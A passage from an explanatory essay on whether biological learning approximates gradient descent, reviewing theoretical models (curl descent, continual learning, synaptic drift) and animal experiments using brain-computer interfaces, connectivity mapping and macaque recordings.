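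Shoji and colleagues can write the spiral as natural gradient descent, using a metric that varies from point to point. Ninou and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't cover their rule. The matrix that flips the signs would give some steps a negative squared length, so it isn't a metric. The theorem also requires the loss to decrease over time, and it doesn't when the synaptic strengths circle forever.

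The first reason isn't decisive, because whenever the loss is falling, Shoji and colleagues' construction gives a different matrix that is a metric. The second is correct, but a network that circles forever isn't learning. The run that starts at (2, 0.4) ends with a lower loss, and it meets Shoji and colleagues' definition of effective learning if the time window is long enough. So the two papers are compatible. *Curl Descent* refutes the idea that a useful learning rule must be gradient descent on some objective, and shows that a network can improve in the long run by getting worse first. It doesn't show that a small change can improve performance without correlating with the gradient.

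Ninou and colleagues are also cautious about applying their model to brains. They studied only networks with two layers of synapses, a single output and random, unstructured inputs, and they assigned the flips by sending neuron. They add that gradient descent might require opposite rules in different types of neuron, because if exciting one neuron helps performance and exciting another hurts it, their synapses should respond in opposite ways.

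### When following the gradient does harm

Following the current task's gradient, even perfectly, can be a mistake if the animal also needs to remember the previous task. In *Beyond gradients*, which doesn't cite the essay, Scott and Frank (2024) argue that brains could do better by departing from that gradient. They accept that a synaptic change affects performance only if it overlaps with the gradient of some loss.

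For one layer of neurons, the gradient is the product of two lists: the layer's inputs x, and the changes g in its outputs that would affect the loss most. The overlap between the gradients of tasks 1 and 2 is therefore

(g₁ · g₂)(x₁ · x₂)

If either factor is zero, learning one task doesn't disturb the other. A network can make one of them zero by restricting which inputs or outputs a new task can affect.

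For example, suppose a neuron with synaptic strengths (1, 0) has learned to respond with 1 to the input (1, 0). It must then learn to respond with 0 to the input (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent changes the strengths to (0.64, −0.48), which solves the new task but reduces the response to the old input to 0.64. If the neuron changes only its second synapse, its strengths become (1, −0.75), which solves both tasks. This change is 37 degrees away from the new task's steepest descent, so it still correlates with the gradient.

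In Scott and Frank's model, surprise determines when this happens. When the input differs sharply from recent inputs, the network treats it as a new task and stops changing in the directions it used for earlier tasks. They trained networks on 80 random tasks, one after another, each pairing an input of 100 numbers with a target of 20 numbers. Their model converged to the best solution for the whole series, while gradient descent on each task in turn did not.

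Richards and Kording can accept this argument, because it concerns which objective the brain should improve. If an animal needs all 80 skills, its objective covers all of them. The gradient of the latest task is a poor guide to that objective, so a good approximation to the full objective's gradient may look like a bad approximation to the latest task's gradient. This makes their idea harder to test, since experimenters usually know only the task they have set.

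In its published assessment of *Beyond gradients*, the journal eLife called the study "valuable" and its evidence "solid", but noted that the tests covered only linear networks. One reviewer objected that any update rule, including ordinary gradient descent, fits the theory's general equation, much the same complaint as the one about natural gradients. Another said the test problems were very simple and tailored to the method's strengths. That reviewer also worried that once the network stops changing in some direction, it seems never to regain the ability to do so, which leaves it unclear what would happen if an old task came back with something new to learn.

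## What animal experiments show

To test whether learning follows a gradient, an experimenter has to know which way the gradient points, which requires knowing how each neuron affects performance. Nobody knows this for most behaviour. If someone recorded your brain while you learned the piano, they could see neural activity change as you improved, but not which neurons would have to become more active for you to play better.

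Brain-computer interfaces let experimenters know part of the gradient in advance. The device reads the activity of a few neurons and turns it into an outcome that matters to the animal. The experimenter chooses which neurons affect that outcome and in which direction.

### Teaching signals for individual neurons

Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues used this method in "Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites", which Nature published in February 2026. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes the experiment in *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026). The interface used only eight to ten neurons, in two groups. To earn a sugary reward, a mouse had to make one group more active and keep the other quiet, while a visual display showed its progress. At first the mice earned rewards only by chance, but within a week they had learned to produce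 the right activity.

If performance is the activity of the first group minus that of the second, its slope with respect to a neuron's activity is +1 in the first group and −1 in the second. The two groups should therefore receive signals of opposite sign if the brain sends errors backwards, as in backpropagation or feedback alignment, whereas every neuron should receive the same signal if the brain broadcasts a single reward signal.

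The team looked for these signals in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input, while also recording the cell bodies. They concluded that the dendrites of the two groups received opposing error signals during learning. When they inhibited the signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific teaching signals. MIT's article doesn't give the number of mice or the effect sizes, so it's hard to judge from it how strong or consistent the signals were.

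Opposing signals are hard to explain if the cortex learns only from a broadcast reward, so the result favours the theories in which errors travel backwards. It doesn't show that synapses follow a gradient. The signals resemble the slope for each receiving neuron, but a synapse's own slope also depends on the sending neuron's activity, and the team didn't measure whether synapses changed in proportion to their slopes. Inhibiting the dendrites might also have stopped learning for a more mundane reason, such as making those neurons harder for the mouse to control.

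It is also unclear where the signals come from. The experimenters chose the neurons, so the mouse can't have inherited feedback connections of the right sign for this task. Its brain must have learned the signs by trial and error. A broadcast reward may have first trained the areas that send the feedback, in which case both kinds of theory are partly right.

A dendritic signal might also help guide the animal's current movement without driving learning. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained 22 mice to lick a left or right spout in response to tones, then moved both spouts to the right so that the left one partly blocked the old rightward lick. On trials that called for a right lick, mice aimed right but hit the left spout 42% of the time, up from 6% before the move. They made a corrective movement after only some of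 these errors, which let the team distinguish activity related to the error from activity related to the correction. The extra dendritic activity that appeared with errors was associated with the corrections. These recordings come from the frontal cortex during a different task, so they don't overturn Francioni and Harnett's interpretation, but they show why a signal that follows a mistake need not be an instruction to change synapses.

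A study in *Science* found that single neurons compare information about a rule with information from the senses, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026). This also suggests that elaborate signals inside a neuron may simply be part of making the current decision.

### Measuring connections before and after learning

Learning from a broadcast reward remains a serious alternative, and songbirds seem to have a circuit suited to it. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes three signals that meet at one type of neuron: the current moment in the song, a copy of the bird's random variation, and dopamine, which indicates whether the song went better than expected. If the second signal follows the first by about 15 milliseconds, the synapse keeps a temporary trace that allows dopamine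 to change the synapse. The separate copy could prevent the bias that arises when random variation can't be distinguished from the neuron's ordinary activity. The evidence comes from anatomy and a detailed simulation rather than recordings of synapses changing.

Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues (2025) tested a rule of this kind in mice and reported the results in a conference abstract, *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning*. They simplified the exact gradient of performance into a three-factor rule, then compared its predictions with measured changes in activity and connections in the motor cortex. The rule fitted the data better than many other three-factor rules.

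This evidence bears more directly on Richards and Kording's biological claim than the dendritic recordings do, because it is about connections. But the abstract doesn't report how much better the rule fitted, and it mentions only other three-factor rules as competitors. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Credit Assignment During Learning* names backpropagation and three-factor learning as the two candidates that this kind of experiment should distinguish. Either could be consistent with Richards and Kording's claim, since both can estimate a gradient.

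*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, a 2026 preprint by largely the same team (Daie, Aitken and colleagues), describes the experimental method in full. A single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex moved a spout towards the mouse's mouth. If the spout arrived within ten seconds, the mouse could drink. The ten mice improved within minutes, and by the 40th trial the controlling neuron's average response had grown 2.2-fold.

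The team picked a new neuron for each session, which changes the gradient. In the median session, the controlling neuron's activity rose more than that of 86% of its neighbours, while the previous day's neuron showed no significant change. A gradient account predicts this shift, but so does any theory in which the mouse works out what earns a reward. The effect was also unreliable, since in a quarter of sessions the controlling neuron ranked no higher than the 15th percentile.

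To map connections, Daie and colleagues used light to activate groups of ten neurons and measured how nearby neurons responded. They repeated this the next day, after more learning. In six mice, neurons whose activity had become more correlated with a group's activity also tended to respond more strongly to that group than before. The correlation between these two changes was weak, at about 0.06 across 82,000 combinations of neuron and group, and the data were noisy, but chance is an unlikely explanation. In the team's model networks, the relationship appeared when learning changed connections within the motor cortex, but not when it changed only the inputs from elsewhere. At least some of the learning therefore probably happens inside the motor cortex.

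One prediction failed. Daie and colleagues had expected learning to strengthen connections from neurons that were active just before the reward, when the spout moved most. Instead, the changes centred on neurons that were active before the trial began. They offer two explanations:

- Small changes to these neurons have an unusually large effect on what happens next, so good credit assignment would target them.
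- These neurons are simply more plastic, perhaps because chemicals such as dopamine reach them more easily.

Under the first explanation, plasticity is greatest where the slopes are steepest, while under the second it is unrelated to the slopes. The data fit both, and choosing between them would require measuring how much each connection affects performance.

The models also suggest that if the mouse brain estimates a gradient, it does so roughly. When Daie and colleagues trained their networks with ordinary backpropagation, the changes were much more concentrated on the controlling neuron than in the mice. They got more widespread changes by adding random errors to the feedback. Since they added the errors to match the mice, the match isn't independent evidence for noisy backpropagation.

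### Predicting changes across a whole brain area

Another approach is to test whether a network trained by gradient descent ends up changing in the same way as a brain, without looking at individual synapses. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) applies this approach to the inferior temporal cortex, which monkeys use to recognise objects.

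The researchers trained three macaques to tell apart eight objects, such as a bear, a car and a chair, in 800 images with varied positions, sizes and backgrounds. They compared these animals' neural activity with that of three untrained macaques while all six passively viewed images. At the median, recording sites in the trained animals were 63% more selective between objects. A linear classifier could also identify the objects about 23% more accurately from the trained animals' activity. These differences were much smaller than the improvement in behaviour, so most of the learning probably happened in other brain areas.

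The gradient account has to explain why the inferior temporal cortex changed moderately, rather than not at all or as much as the monkeys' behaviour did. Sörensen and colleagues took artificial networks that could already recognise images and trained 660 versions on the monkeys' task by gradient descent. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the trained monkeys. In 59 of those, the layer that best matched the inferior temporal cortex reproduced the size of the change on all three of the researchers' measures.

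The 59 successful networks also predicted results that Sörensen and colleagues hadn't used to select them. In the trained monkeys, neural activity carried more information about an object's position and size, though training had never rewarded this, but not significantly more about its rotation. The networks that best matched the original measures also came closest to reproducing the increases for position and size.

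This is impressive as a prediction, but it provides little evidence about the learning rule. All three training methods used gradient descent, so the study didn't test networks that improved in some other way. Most of the networks that matched the monkeys' performance failed at least one of the three measures, so gradient descent on the right task isn't enough to predict the changes. Sörensen and colleagues use gradient descent to work out how a network *should* change to improve at a task, and they say that it may not mirror the brain's learning mechanism. They also point out that they compared different animals rather than following the same ones through training.

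### Sudden changes and random ones

All of these experiments studied learning over many trials, but some plasticity is much faster. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes one form, called behavioural timescale plasticity, that may link events several seconds apart.

This may be a problem for Richards and Kording, because the mathematical link between improvement and the gradient holds only for small changes. Whether it is one has to be inferred, and depends on what counts as small. For the neuron with a teacher described earlier, doubling η from 0.1 to 0.2 takes the output to its target in a single step, and the error grows only if η is above 0.4.

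Learning from one experience can still be gradient descent, provided the step isn't too large for the curvature of the loss. To find out whether behavioural timescale plasticity is a problem for the essay's argument, experimenters would need to know how large its changes are compared with that curvature, and whether they improve anything. If the changes are too large, the argument wouldn't cover them, though slower forms of plasticity could still follow gradients.

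Synapses also change when the animal doesn't seem to be learning anything. Raman and O'Leary, in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, review experiments in which researchers silenced neural activity or blocked known forms of plasticity. Synapses usually kept changing at half their normal rate or more. The rate was about 50% of normal in the visual cortex of adult mice and about 75% in some cultures of rat neurons. If most synaptic change is unrelated to learning, the brain might seem unable to follow a gradient accurately.

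Raman and O'Leary show that this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each short period, a network's synapses make a random step of size r and then a corrective step of size c, which lowers the loss. The random step is as likely to go uphill as downhill, so on average it does harm only through curvature, and that harm is ½hᵣr², where hᵣ is the average curvature in random directions. The corrective step gains sc, where s is the slope in its direction, and loses ½h꜀c² to curvature. The loss stays level when the gains and losses cancel, which happens when

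s = ½h꜀c + ½hᵣr²/c

A network close to its best performance has little slope left, so the best corrective step is the one that makes s smallest:

c = r · √(hᵣ/h꜀)

Near a minimum, the gradient points mostly along the most sharply curved directions, so an accurate correction has a high h꜀. If h꜀ is four times hᵣ, for example, the best corrective step is half the size of the random one. A poor estimate of the gradient points in a more random direction, so h꜀ is closer to hᵣ and the two steps should be about equal. A larger share of synaptic change should therefore look like noise in a brain that estimates the gradient more accurately.

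Random drift alone is therefore no evidence against gradient-following, and little evidence for it. Raman and O'Leary's basic prediction, that corrective changes should be no larger than random ones, barely depends on how the corrections work. Several of the measurements also come from neurons in a dish, which had no task to remember.

### Why the gradient is hard to measure

In the podcast interview *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the theoretical neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow calls our ignorance of how learning works the biggest hole in neuroscience. He says the brain doesn't do gradient descent but might approximate it, and that we don't know what the approximations are "because we can't measure it yet".

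A direct measurement would require knowing how much each synapse changed and how much a slight change in it would have affected performance. The second quantity, the slope, is harder to measure. Adjusting each synapse in turn and testing the animal would take far too long, and the slopes would shift as the animal learned. A brain-computer interface gives the slopes only for the activity of the neurons it reads. The slope for any other neuron depends on the wiring between it and those neurons. Mapping connections with light helps, but the responses include signals that travel through intermediate neurons, so they don't isolate single synapses.

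Changes that don't affect performance may be easier to study. *Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025) analyses monkeys that control a cursor on a screen. The neural activity varies in about 100 dimensions and the cursor moves in only two, so many changes in activity don't move the cursor. The gradient with respect to activity is zero in those directions. Learning rules equally good at moving the cursor might therefore produce different changes in those directions, and the project tries to use these differences to tell the rules apart.

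Francioni and Harnett's task would allow another test. Once a mouse had learned it, an experimenter could swap the two groups of neurons, so that the group that had to be active now had to be quiet, and vice versa. This would reverse the gradient for both groups. If the brain tracks the gradient, the dendritic signals should reverse too, and the connections onto each group should then start to change in the opposite direction. An experimenter would have to record the dendrites and map the connections in the same mice to see both changes.
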